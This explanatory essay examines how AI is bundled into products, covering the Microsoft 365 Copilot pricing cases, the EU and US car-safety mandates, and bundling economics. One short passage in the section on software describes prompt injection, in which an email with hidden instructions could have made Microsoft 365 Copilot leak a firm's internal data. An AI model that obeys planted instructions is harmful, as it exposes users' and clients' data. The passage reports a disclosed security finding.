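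## Regulating how AI is sold, and the Microsoft 365 cases

Some people would let companies build AI into whatever they make and regulate only how they sell it. A seller would have to state plainly what the product now costs, what alternatives the customer could buy, and how to buy them. Under such a rule, Microsoft could put Copilot in every copy of Word, but it could not leave subscribers thinking they had to give up Word to avoid paying for Copilot.

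Rules on how AI is sold require much less of sellers than a guarantee of a version without AI would. An honest email to customers costs almost nothing, whereas a second version of a program needs years of testing and repair. Legislators also don't have to define AI, because a rule against hiding a cheaper plan applies whether the more expensive plan adds Copilot or more storage. Much of the law already exists. Regulators in Australia, Italy and the United Kingdom have used general consumer law to challenge how Microsoft sold Copilot to households, and Texas has sued television makers over software that tracks what people watch.

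Disclosure helps most if people pay for unwanted AI because they don't know about an alternative. The Microsoft 365 cases are a good test of this because an alternative existed, and most of the argument is about whether Microsoft told people about it.

### Microsoft 365 in Australia

Microsoft 365 includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added Copilot to the Personal and Family plans in Australia, eleven weeks before doing so worldwide. It announced in a blog post that existing subscribers would pay more from their next renewal. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for the Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for the Family plan.

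Microsoft also sent two emails to subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. The ACCC gives the example of someone who bought a year of the Personal plan on 19 April 2024. On 9 January 2025, Microsoft emailed to say it was adding AI features and that the price would be A$159 from April. It wrote again on 13 April to say it would charge A$159 unless the subscriber cancelled two days before the renewal date, which left four days to decide. On 19 April the subscription renewed at the higher price.

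Neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned the cheaper Classic plans. To find them, a subscriber had to open the subscriptions section of their Microsoft account and select "Cancel subscription". Only the next page offered a move to Classic, so a subscriber who wanted to keep Word and never selected that option would not have seen the offer. The ACCC drew on complaints and on discussions on forums such as Reddit, and says consumer reports were critical in identifying the offer inside the cancellation process.

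From January 2025, subscribers could also turn Copilot off with a switch, according to Maddocks. Someone on the Personal plan who used the switch still paid A$159, while someone who found the Classic plan paid A$109. A subscriber who found the switch first might reasonably have concluded that there was no other option.

In October 2025, the ACCC sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court, alleging that they had misled about 2.7 million people. The regulator's chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, alleged that Microsoft had deliberately concealed the cheaper Classic plans to move more people onto the more expensive ones. She also said that many people would not cancel lightly, because the bundle has few substitutes. Many subscribers were therefore unlikely to find the cheaper plan, which appeared only once they began to cancel.

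If all 2.7 million had paid the increase for one year, Microsoft would have collected between A$108 million and A$135 million extra, depending on how many had each plan. Its gain from the emails must be smaller, since some subscribers wanted Copilot and others would have ignored any mention of Classic. The difference could affect the penalty, because the maximum for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit the company obtained from it. If the court cannot determine the benefit, the second figure becomes 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the period of the breach. To calculate the benefit, a court would have to estimate how many people would have chosen the version without AI if Microsoft had told them about it.

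Microsoft apologized and offered refunds in November 2025, but this did not end the case. The ACCC is also seeking penalties and court orders about Microsoft's conduct.

### When silence is misleading

A seller does not usually have to mention every cheaper product it sells. Maddocks explains that under Australian law, silence is misleading when customers could reasonably expect the seller to disclose information that is likely to affect their decision. Courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary reader, so a message can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A café that leaves small coffees off its menu has probably misled nobody. But if a customer asks what sizes there are and the waiter replies "you can have a large", the customer will assume there is no small.

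Microsoft admits the price increases and the wording of the emails. It also admits that neither the emails nor the October post mentioned Classic, but denies that it had to mention it. Its argument about what a subscription buys does not explain why it left Classic out.

Microsoft's more direct answer is that Classic was a "retention offer", meant only for people who had already started to cancel. Many companies make such offers. A phone company may give an unadvertised discount to a customer who threatens to leave, and few people would call its ordinary bills misleading. Microsoft adds that Classic was a downgrade because it was frozen and temporary.

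The comparison with a phone discount is weak, however. The phone company is going below its normal price to keep a customer, while Microsoft was offering subscribers what they already had at the price they already paid. The more expensive plan was the change. The lack of AI updates is also an odd drawback to cite for a plan meant to leave out AI. Microsoft's point that the plan was temporary is stronger, because a subscriber might want to know that before choosing it, but Microsoft could have said so in the email.

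Microsoft also relies on a support article and a blog post that it published around the worldwide launch on 16 January 2025. In the post, Microsoft said that existing subscribers with recurring billing could switch to plans without Copilot, such as Basic, or "for a limited time" to Classic. The post is its best evidence against the charge of concealment, because anyone could read it. But it also undermines the claim that Classic was a retention offer, because Microsoft was telling all existing subscribers about the plan, not just those who were about to leave. In the ACCC's example, Microsoft still left Classic out of the second email, which it sent almost three months after the post.

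Finally, Microsoft argues that the emails gave people enough notice. The first included a link to "Learn more about how to manage your subscription, including how to cancel", and the second told readers they could cancel at any time by managing their subscription. But subscribers who had decided to keep their subscription had little reason to follow instructions for cancelling it.

Microsoft also disputes that its Australian subsidiary, which it describes as a reseller, is responsible for emails that the American parent prepared. The ACCC argues that the subsidiary, as the seller of the subscriptions, adopted the messages. This dispute could decide which company is liable, but it does not affect what subscribers understood.

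Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle with its main arguments, because the emails presented two choices and left out a cheaper third. The firm thinks the fact that Classic is temporary may affect what Microsoft has to do for subscribers more than whether it broke the law. That seems right on the facts Microsoft admits, though the court had not ruled when Maddocks published its analysis in July 2026. If the court accepted the retention argument, other companies could show their versions without AI only to customers who start to cancel, and not mention them at renewal.

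A win for the ACCC would not show that disclosure works well. The regulator believes that many subscribers would have chosen Classic if they had known about it, which is plausible when the saving was A$50 a year for the same programs. But automatic renewal puts people on whichever plan the seller has chosen, so someone who never opens the email, or reads it and does nothing, pays A$159 however clearly Microsoft has written it.

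### The Italian and British inquiries

The Italian inquiry comes closer to challenging the default. On 26 June 2026, the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced an investigation into two Microsoft companies over the price of Microsoft 365. It suspects that Microsoft gave customers the information in fragments, without making it clear enough that the subscription now included Copilot and Designer, another AI service. In Australia, by contrast, Microsoft's first email told subscribers about the AI features, and the dispute is about the plan the email left out.

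The Italian authority also says that Microsoft seems to have put customers on the more expensive plan by default unless they used their right to withdraw. It thinks the way Microsoft communicated the change may have been an "aggressive practice", which unduly restricts people's freedom to choose. If the authority also ruled that sellers may not treat silence as agreement to a higher price, Microsoft would need each customer's consent before charging for Copilot, which would protect people who don't read their email. But the authority has so far based its suspicion of aggression on Microsoft's communications, so a clearer message might satisfy it.

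In the United Kingdom, Microsoft gave existing Personal and Family subscribers Copilot at no extra cost from January 2025 until their subscription period ended, according to the London law firm Slaughter and May. It then moved them automatically to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. Annual Personal subscribers paid £25 more a year. This was close to a free trial, because many people had months to find out whether they liked Copilot before paying for it, but Microsoft treated doing nothing as agreement to pay.

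The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer and competition law in the UK, opened an investigation on 27 July 2026 and announced it two days later. It is examining whether Microsoft's messages before renewal misled customers, and whether they included the key facts about the plans and the difference in cost. According to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), it had made no finding at that stage and planned to gather evidence until December, with an update due by the end of the year.

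The CMA can now decide for itself that a company has broken British consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to Slaughter and May. The government expects new rules against "subscription traps" to take effect in spring 2027, but the Microsoft investigation relies on the existing law on unfair commercial practices.

An earlier British case suggests a more modest outcome. When the CMA investigated Microsoft's automatically renewing gaming memberships, the company formally undertook to make its practices fairer and agreed to offer refunds to certain customers. A similar settlement over Microsoft 365 would return money to some subscribers and improve the next renewal notice, but it would not require Microsoft to keep selling the Classic plans.

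Enforcement also takes time. The person in the ACCC's example first paid the higher price in April 2025, and a second annual renewal fell due in April 2026, three months before Maddocks analysed Microsoft's defence. Compensation can make up for the loss of A$50 or A$100 fairly well, but it is less useful to someone who wanted Copilot out of their documents during those two years and didn't know about the switch.

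### Competition law and bundled AI

Consumer law deals with what Microsoft told its customers, while competition law deals with its power over them, which may leave them with little choice even when they know every price. The two can lead to different remedies, and the CMA is pursuing Microsoft under both.

On 14 May 2026, the CMA opened a separate inquiry into the software that Microsoft sells to businesses and public bodies. Under a 2024 law, the CMA has nine months to decide whether a company has "strategic market status", which means substantial and entrenched market power in the UK. A company can have this status without having done anything wrong. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the CMA proposed giving Microsoft this status on 16 October. Google already has it for search, and Apple and Google have it for their mobile platforms.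 Consultation has closed, and a final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

The proposal covers operating systems for personal computers and servers, office suites, security software and a common type of database (Woollacott, *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, 2026). The CMA attributes Microsoft's strength to barriers to switching, including commercial practices and the advantages of using programs that work together. It also commissioned interviews with Microsoft's British customers about their alternatives and whether they could move to them (CMA, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem*, 2026). Their answers could help show how many businesses are captive buyers.

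As Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business?* explains, designation would allow the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are legal duties written for one company's future behaviour. Designation alone would not change how Microsoft sells Copilot. Before deciding on any requirements, the CMA plans to investigate whether bundling discourages customers from buying alternatives, whether they can freely choose the best AI tools, and whether other AI companies can compete with Copilot on equal terms.

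A made-up example shows why bundling might put them off. Suppose a rival's AI assistant is worth £8 a month per employee to a firm, and Copilot is worth £5. If each were sold separately for £6, the firm would choose the rival's. Now suppose Copilot comes with the office suite. The firm already has an assistant worth £5, so the rival's adds only £3 of value and still costs £6. The firm doesn't buy it, even though it thinks the rival's product is better and may be paying for Copilot through a higher price for the suite.

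Microsoft disagrees with the proposed designation. A spokesperson told Ingham that all its products, including Copilot, are "open and interoperable", so customers can use them alongside competing services. That would answer a complaint that a rival's assistant doesn't work with Word, but it would not help the firm in the example, which has already paid for an assistant.

The CMA's inquiry also does not quite fit the buyer who wants no AI. The regulator wants customers to be able to "mix-and-match software and AI services" from competing suppliers. It has in mind a firm that wants Word with another company's assistant. Even if the CMA achieved this completely, with five assistants competing on equal terms inside Word, a law firm that wants none of them could still lack a suitable product.

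The Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, an interest group, has asked the CMA to impose a stronger remedy by making Microsoft "de-bundle certain aspects of its suites". If the CMA applied this to Copilot, Microsoft would have to sell the office programs without it. Firms that preferred a rival's assistant and firms that wanted none could then buy the same package. For office software in the UK, this would come very close to a guarantee. But the duty would fall on Microsoft alone, and the CMA would need a price rule to stop Microsoft charging as much without Copilot as with it.

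A remedy of this kind depends on market power. The CMA could not use it against a small software company that dropped its version without AI, however much its customers objected. Competition law therefore protects the option of buying without AI only if a regulator has shown that a company is powerful enough and then decides that the bundle is a problem. Defenders of the market may find this limit reassuring, since customers of a small company can usually go elsewhere.

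### When there is no plain version to disclose

Google put Gemini into Workspace in the same month that Microsoft took Copilot to subscribers worldwide. Both companies added AI to an existing product and raised its price, but they differed in how they treated customers who didn't want the AI.

| Plan | Price before AI | Price with AI | Saving for an existing customer who refused the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
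| Microsoft 365 Personal, Australia | A$109 a year | A$159 a year | A$50 a year, on Classic |
| Microsoft 365 Family, Australia | A$139 a year | A$179 a year | A$40 a year, on Classic |
| Google Workspace Business Standard | $12 per person a month | $14 per person a month | None |

A disclosure rule would have changed little for Google, which said openly that the price was going up and, apart from custom editions with restrictions, had no version without Gemini to conceal. Legislators could also make Google state how much of the $14 pays for Gemini, but the figure would be somewhat arbitrary, because a company that sells several things at one price can divide the total among them in many ways. Google might say $2, or it might attribute part of the increase to other improvements. Either way, a firm that decided Gemini wasn't worth the stated amount would still have to pay $14.

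Microsoft treated customers who didn't want AI better on price than Google did. It made a version without AI, called Classic, for existing subscribers and kept it at the old price, at least for a while. But Microsoft, not Google, is in court, because its emails to subscribers left out this cheaper option. If Microsoft had never created Classic, the emails would have correctly described the choice as paying more or cancelling.

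This gives companies a reason not to create a plain version. The incentive may be weak, since a company can avoid legal trouble more simply by mentioning the plan, and Classic presumably kept some subscribers who would otherwise have left. But a company could lose a lot of money by telling customers about a cheaper plan if many of them would choose it. In that case, withdrawing the plan is legal and more profitable, unless enough people would cancel.

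Microsoft was already phasing out its plans without AI when the regulators stepped in. In the UK, it had stopped selling the original Personal and Family plans to new subscribers, and only existing subscribers could switch to Classic, for a limited time. When the ACCC sued Microsoft, it advised Australians who had not renewed since 8 July 2025 that they might still find Classic by starting to cancel, but warned that the plans and prices were "entirely in Microsoft's control". Once Microsoft ends Classic, subscribers will not be able to choose the old plan, however clear the renewal email is.

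## The safety case for compulsory AI, in cars and beyond

Supporters of a mandate think some AI systems should be compulsory, as brakes and headlights are in new cars. They accept that buyers' wishes count, but don't think those wishes settle the matter when other people bear part of the risk.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. A legislature that follows this principle can require a technology in a product only if it shows that the product endangers people other than the buyer, that the technology reduces the danger by a useful amount, and that no milder measure would work nearly as well. Car systems vary a good deal in how well they meet these conditions.

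### What became compulsory in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), usually called the General Safety Regulation, lists systems that manufacturers must build into new vehicles. The requirements took effect in stages because manufacturers needed more time to develop the harder ones, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). Each new requirement applied to newly approved models two years before it applied to all new cars.

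| Date | Newly approved models | Every new car |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Speed assistance, drowsiness warning, lane-keeping, reversing detection, crash recorder, braking for vehicles and obstacles | No change |
| 7 July 2024 | Distraction warning, braking for pedestrians and cyclists | The systems required in new models since 2022 |
| 7 July 2026 | No change | Distraction warning, braking for pedestrians and cyclists |

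Speed assistance uses road signs, a map or both to identify the speed limit, and alerts the driver when the car exceeds it. Lane-keeping helps when the car is drifting out of its lane and a collision may be close. The crash recorder stores readings such as speed and braking from just before, during and after a collision.

The Regulation sets out what each system must detect and do, but not how. A manufacturer would be free to recognise cyclists without machine learning if it could. But manufacturers usually rely on machine learning for this, so the Regulation has made it very hard to sell an ordinary car without AI, even though it does not require AI in such cars.

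Drivers who object still have some alternatives. A buyer who doesn't want a camera watching their face can buy a used car, an option that subscribers to office software don't have. Service Public's *New cars* (2026), a French government notice, explains that owners of existing cars don't have to add anything. Companies that make fewer than 1,500 vehicles a year have so far had to meet only the requirements that larger manufacturers met in 2024. The notice also warns that manufacturers may withdraw some older models that cannot take the new equipment.

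The rules also affect buyers in places that have not adopted them. In the Department for Transport's *EXPLANATORY MEMORANDUM FOR EUROPEAN UNION LEGISLATION/DOCUMENTS* (2023), British officials expected most cars in Great Britain to have the system even though the distraction rules had not been adopted there, because manufacturers would rather not pay to build separate models for each market. Driver monitoring also earns a car points in the Euro NCAP safety ratings. A mandate in a large market can thus remove cars without the system from a smaller market whose legislators never voted on the mandate.

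### How distraction warning works

The system depends on a camera that follows the driver's gaze. The European Commission's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) require it to switch on automatically above 20 km/h, and allow it up to a minute of driving at or above that speed to calibrate itself to the driver.

Under the rules, looking through the windscreen or windows, or within 10 degrees of them, counts as attending to the road. Warnings concern the area more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye line, where a driver would look to read a phone. This area includes the lap, the footwell and usually much of the centre console. Glances at the roof or far over the shoulder do not normally count towards a warning.

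The system starts timing when the driver's gaze enters the lower area. It must warn the driver within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. Manufacturers may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions. In 3.5 seconds, a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 126 metres at 130 km/h, so the system detects a driver who has stopped watching the road but will often warn too late to prevent a crash caused by a shorter glance.

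The warning combines a light or message with a sound or vibration, and may grow stronger until the driver looks up. A proper look at the road, rather than a flicker of the eyes, restarts the timer. But a review for the European Commission noted that distracted drivers commonly glance back and forth, and cited research that set the limit at two seconds of looking away in any six. A driver who reads a message for three seconds, looks up for one and reads again would exceed that limit, but might never set off a system built to the legal minimum.

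The rules on data are strict. The system may not identify the driver by their face. It may retain only the data it needs to work, within a closed loop, and the Regulation requires it to delete that data immediately after processing and bars third parties from accessing it. The testing is looser. In the authorities' spot checks, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard unless the manufacturer chooses to allow them, so a car can pass these checks without being tested on how well it reads the eyes of drivers with glasses or beards.

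Other countries may soon have the same rules. In March 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted a regulation based on the European one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

### What drivers may switch off

European law makes the equipment compulsory but leaves much of its use to the driver.

| System | Can the driver switch it off? | When does it come back on? |
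|---|---|---|
| Speed assistance | Yes | At the next start |
| Distraction warning | Yes, though the manufacturer may let drivers silence the warning rather than stop the system | At the next start |
| Emergency braking | Yes, by a sequence of actions | At the next start |
| Lane-keeping | Yes, by a separate sequence of actions | At the next start |
| Crash recorder | No | It stays on |

Drivers can also override the braking and lane-keeping systems while they operate, and speed assistance must not prevent drivers from exceeding the limit. According to the preamble to the Regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, drivers can turn speed assistance off because bad weather and conflicting road markings can cause false warnings.

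The restart rule makes it tedious to refuse speed assistance. Someone who starts the car three times a day has to turn it off about 1,100 times a year. Legislators evidently wanted drivers to be able to escape a faulty warning on one journey without leaving the system off permanently. That is a sensible compromise for emergency braking, which drivers rarely notice. But if speed assistance misreads signs every day, drivers will mostly learn to turn it off without thinking.

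Drivers seem to judge systems by how annoying they are. In a study published in 2018, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, checked nearly 1,000 cars brought to dealers for servicing. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane systems were on in only 51% of the cars that had them. These figures are a poor guide to what European drivers do now, because they are old and American law did not require either system to turn back on at each start.

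### How many crashes the systems prevent

The best evidence on emergency braking comes from the United States. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) is by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Nine manufacturers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched these records with police reports from 16 states and found that 7.7 million of the vehicles had been in crashes.

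People may drive cars with emergency braking more or less than cars without it, and the police reports do not record distance driven. The analysts therefore compared crashes that a system might prevent with crashes it could not affect, which served as a measure of exposure to traffic. If cars without the system had 100 crashes of the first kind for every 100 of the second, and cars with it had 51, the analysts would attribute a 49% reduction to the system. They also adjusted for differences in drivers, vehicles and conditions.

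One study found that cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often, and that such crashes causing moderate or worse injuries were 55.3% less frequent. The reduction in crashes rose from 44% with older versions to 53% with newer ones. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* describes an earlier analysis of the same vehicles that found a similar rise.

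Pedestrians and cyclists gained much less. Braking systems that detect them reduced injury crashes with people outside a vehicle by 8.5%. The estimated reduction in fatal and serious crashes was 10%, but there were too few such crashes for a firm result. This weakens the case for the mandate, since pedestrians have the strongest claim to protection from somebody else's choice of car. But people in the vehicle ahead did not choose the car behind them either, and there is strong evidence that automatic braking protects them.

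Systems for staying in lane had a weaker effect. Lane warnings alone did not significantly reduce crashes in which a single car left the road. Adding a system that steers reduced such crashes by 5.3%, and those causing moderate or worse injuries by 9.2%. The people injured in these crashes are usually in the car, so Mill's principle offers less support for forcing this system on a driver who travels alone.

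PARTS recorded which systems each car was built with, not which were on at the time of the crash. The results therefore include drivers who had turned the system off, and probably understate the system's effect when it is on. This is arguably the better measure for judging a mandate that lets drivers turn the system off.

Europe has made speed assistance and distraction warning compulsory on much less evidence than exists for emergency braking. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, has cited a forecast that speed assistance could cut road deaths by a fifth. But a forecast has to assume how drivers will respond, and the Regulation requires only a warning that they can ignore. The Commission must report by 7 July 2027 on how accurate speed assistance is in real driving. The Department for Transport expected distraction warning to deter phone use but called its overall impact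 "difficult to establish".

### What a 5% opt-out would cost

In this example, 100,000 cars without emergency braking would rear-end another vehicle 600 times a year and injure a pedestrian or cyclist 40 times. Both figures are round assumptions, roughly in line with American crash and registration totals. The reductions are the ones PARTS measured.

| Crashes a year among 100,000 cars | Into the vehicle ahead | Injuring a pedestrian or cyclist |
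|---|---|---|
| No car has emergency braking | 600 | 40 |
| Every car has it | 305 | 36.6 |
| 5% of buyers go without | 320 | 36.8 |

Fitting the system to every car prevents about 295 rear-end crashes a year. If 5% of buyers refuse it, about 15 of those crashes still happen, and one more pedestrian or cyclist is hurt roughly every six years. This assumes that people who refuse are average drivers. If they crash twice as often as others, about 30 of the crashes still happen.

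The same loss looks larger in national figures. When NHTSA issued its braking rule in 2024, it expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year (Claims Journal, 2024). Exempting a random 5% of cars would mean about 18 more deaths and 1,200 more injuries a year.

Whether that is too much depends on what the objectors would gain. Emergency braking does nothing on nearly every journey, collects nothing the driver needs to notice, and can be overridden, so a person forced to own it gives up very little. Fifteen collisions seem a lot to accept to spare 5,000 people such a small imposition. The balance is less clear for a distraction camera, which tracks the driver's eyes on every trip and has not yet been shown to prevent crashes.

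### Braking without a legal deadline

Defenders of the market can point out that American carmakers have almost stopped selling new vehicles without automatic emergency braking, even with no law in force. In 2016, 20 manufacturers together promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit it to at least 95% of their vehicles. They have now met the last target, which covered heavier pickups and vans, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

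But the promise was easy to meet. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a single test at 12 or 25 mph. NHTSA's rule requires systems that avoid hitting other vehicles at up to 62 mph and recognise pedestrians in the dark. A mandate can improve a technology that everybody already has, which matters when the voluntary version does little for pedestrians.

The higher standard has been hard to meet. NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, dated 24 November 2026. In early tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in poor light. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the change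 "an unnecessary delay".

NHTSA has also asked for evidence about cars that brake when nothing is in the way. A car that does this on a motorway endangers whoever is behind it, so a legislature that makes a system compulsory to protect other road users also has to count any people it injures.

### The American mandate against drunk driving

False alarms are the main obstacle to a far more ambitious American mandate. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law required NHTSA to mandate technology in new cars that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must work passively, without the driver having to blow into a tube or do anything else. NHTSA missed the law's 15 November 2024 deadline for a final rule, though the law allows an extension of up to three years.

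Drunk driving plainly harms others. Crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit killed 12,429 people in 2023, about 30% of all American road deaths, according to NHTSA's February report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). The figure fell to 11,904 in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) cites an IIHS estimate that the technology would eventually save more than 10,000 lives a year, which would require it to stop most drunk drivers.

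NHTSA told Congress that it had found no product on sale that could detect alcohol both passively and accurately. Breath and touch sensors were not ready for cars sold to the public, and most camera systems looked for drowsiness or inattention rather than drunkenness. NHTSA also lacked a test that would tell manufacturers in advance whether a car would pass. It was still studying what a car should do if it detected a drunk driver already on the road, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

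According to the report, even a system that was right 99.9% of the time could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes a year. The total would probably be higher by the agency's own figures, because Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. An error on 0.1% of those trips would mean 227 million mistakes, or nearly one a year for each licensed driver.

Most of those mistakes would fall on sober people, because drunk trips are rare. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million drunk-driving episodes in 2020, about one trip in 1,800. A system that correctly classified 99.9% of both sober and drunk drivers would stop nearly all the drunk trips, but also about 227 million sober ones. Almost two-thirds of the people it stopped would be sober. For nine stops in ten to be correct, it would have to clear about 99.994% of sober drivers, and NHTSA knew of no technology that was claimed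 to come close to even 99.9% accuracy.

A false warning about a glance only irritates a driver for a moment, whereas a car that wrongly refuses to start may leave someone stranded at night or unable to reach a hospital. As a milder measure, courts can make convicted drunk drivers use ignition interlocks, which require a breath sample before the engine will start. NHTSA regards these as proven. Europe's Regulation is also milder, requiring manufacturers to provide a standard connection for an interlock but not the interlock itself.

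Congress has been divided over whether to continue with section 24220. On 22 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block its funding, according to the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026). Carscoops reported that 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats in defeating it. But in June the House Appropriations Committee added a similar ban to a transport funding bill and approved the bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Under the committee's amendment, the transport secretary "may study" the technology instead.

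The law still stands after the committee vote, and the ban would need to pass both chambers and become law before it could hold back any money. But Fix (2026) reported in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* that NHTSA had still not proposed a rule by 24 October. American buyers do not yet have to accept the technology, and on present evidence NHTSA is right not to make them. Requiring it would be right if a system were accurate enough to stop few sober drivers, because the number of deaths is so high.

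### Separating the brakes from the data

Opponents of section 24220 call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that it will let the government watch drivers or disable their cars. MADD replies that the law authorises no tracking, remote shutdown or sharing of driving data. This answers the claim about the government fairly well, but it is less reassuring about manufacturers, because the law may not forbid data collection even though it doesn't authorise it. The European distraction rules do forbid it, by requiring that data be deleted immediately and kept from third parties.

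The case against General Motors (GM) shows why drivers might want such a rule. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, alleged that GM and its OnStar subsidiary had collected drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, and records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving. The companies allegedly sold the data to consumer-reporting agencies without drivers' informed consent, and insurers used it to set prices and refuse cover. An order that became final in January 2026 bars GM from giving such data to those agencies for five years and generally requires it to get consent before collecting data from connected cars.

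The car could be safe without sending any of this data elsewhere. An emergency braking system uses onboard sensors and a computer to measure the distance to an obstacle and apply the brakes within a fraction of a second. It would work just as well in a car with no connection to its maker. Preventing harm to other people justifies requiring drivers to accept automatic braking, but not a record of where they have been.

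Manufacturers can argue that some connections protect people. A remote update can correct braking software that mistakes a shadow for a lorry, and crash records help engineers improve the next version. But these purposes need far less data than GM allegedly sold. Europe's crash recorder stores information only around a collision, works in a closed loop and is not allowed to record details that identify the car or its owner. Authorities may use the records only for accident research and analysis. Drivers could also have updates installed at a garage. Some would put it off, though, and a fault that endangers others may justify making the update itself compulsory.

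### The same test for software

Office software fails the first step of the test, because going without a drafting tool endangers nobody. The safety argument for compulsory AI in cars therefore does not apply to most of the products where people complain about compulsory AI.

In some cases, safety favors the product without AI. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a message, and an AI assistant that reads the message may follow them as if they came from the user. In 2025 the company Aim Security showed that a single email could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a firm's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. A law firm that doesn't use an AI assistant to read email avoids this type of attack, which also protects clients who never chose the software.

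Old software can also endanger other people. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread between computers through a hole in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It disrupted hospitals in England, and the National Audit Office found that every affected health organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported systems. Someone who stays on an old version to avoid AI may therefore pass an infection to people who keep their own machines up to date.

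Those people need the security fix and gain nothing from the AI feature that a seller delivers with it. A company can usually provide the fix without the feature. Lawmakers who wanted to keep a version without AI on sale could require its maker to keep repairing it, and could make exceptions for the few AI features that do protect outsiders. A plausible example is a filter that stops a hijacked account from sending fraudulent email, since it protects the people on the account holder's contact list, even though the account holder may have no use for it.

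## Why a seller drops the version without AI

A company that stops selling its word processor without AI usually does so for commercial reasons, since no law requires it. Perhaps hardly anyone wants the plain version. But the company can also gain by withdrawing a version that many customers prefer, as long as most of them will pay for the AI version rather than leave. The two cases look alike from outside, because in both the plain version disappears and sales hold up. Two small calculations show how each can happen.

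### Why a bundle can earn more

Adams and Yellen, in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (1976), worked out when a seller gains by selling two products together. According to Bakos and Brynjolfsson's summary in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999), they assumed that the seller has no rivals, nobody resells, each person buys at most one of each product, and the pair is worth as much to a buyer as the two products separately.

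Suppose an office suite has two buyers. Buyer A would pay up to $100 a year for the suite and $20 for its AI features, and buyer B would pay up to $70 and $50. The seller knows these sums but has to offer both people the same prices. Each will pay the full amount a product is worth to them, and if two offers are equally good, they take the one meant for them. (A discount of one cent would settle it.)

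In the first case, the AI costs nothing to serve. If the seller prices the suite and the AI separately, it should charge $70 for the suite, which both buyers would pay, because only A would buy at $100. It should charge $50 for the AI, which only B would pay, because a price of $20 would bring in just $40 from the two of them. The total is $190. The suite and the AI together are worth $120 to each buyer, so the seller makes $240 if it sells only the bundle. If it also offers the suite alone for $100, A would buy the suite and B the bundle, for a total of $220. Offering the version without AI therefore loses the seller $20, which A would have paid for AI features that were free to supply.

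Now suppose the AI costs the seller $30 a year for each person who has it. Selling the suite and the AI separately earns $140 from the suite and $20 from B's AI, for a total of $160. The bundle earns $240 less $60 for the AI, which leaves $180. Offering both versions earns $100 from A and $90 from B, for a total of $190.

| Cost of serving AI | Suite and AI priced separately | Pure bundle | Suite alone or bundle |
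|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $190 | $240 | $220 |
| $30 a user | $160 | $180 | $190 |

The seller now keeps the plain version, because supplying A with AI costs $30 and brings in only $20. The seller will keep it whenever that cost is above $20, which is what the AI is worth to A.

Bundling leaves A worse off. Under separate prices, A paid $70 and went without AI. In the bundle, A pays $120, which is $50 more for features worth $20 to A. B pays $120 either way, so the seller's whole gain from bundling comes from A, the customer who cares less about AI. Even when the seller keeps the plain version, A pays $100 for it instead of $70.

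But A would pay something for the AI, so A is not really an objector. If A had no use for the AI, the bundle would be worth only $100 to A. The seller would make $200 by selling the bundle to both buyers at that price and $220 by offering the two versions as before, so it would keep the plain version even if the AI cost nothing to serve. If A disliked the AI enough to pay $20 to avoid it, selling the bundle to both buyers would bring in only $160, at $80 each.

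An off switch brings that $160 back up to $200, because A can then ignore the AI. Bakos and Brynjolfsson assume "free disposal", meaning that an unwanted part does a buyer no harm, and warn that bundling may become unprofitable if some buyers put a negative value on a part, as they might with advertisements. The switch also reduces the seller's gain from adding a separate plain version, from $60 to $20 for each pair of buyers. If a second version is expensive to maintain, the seller may reasonably offer only the version with the switch.

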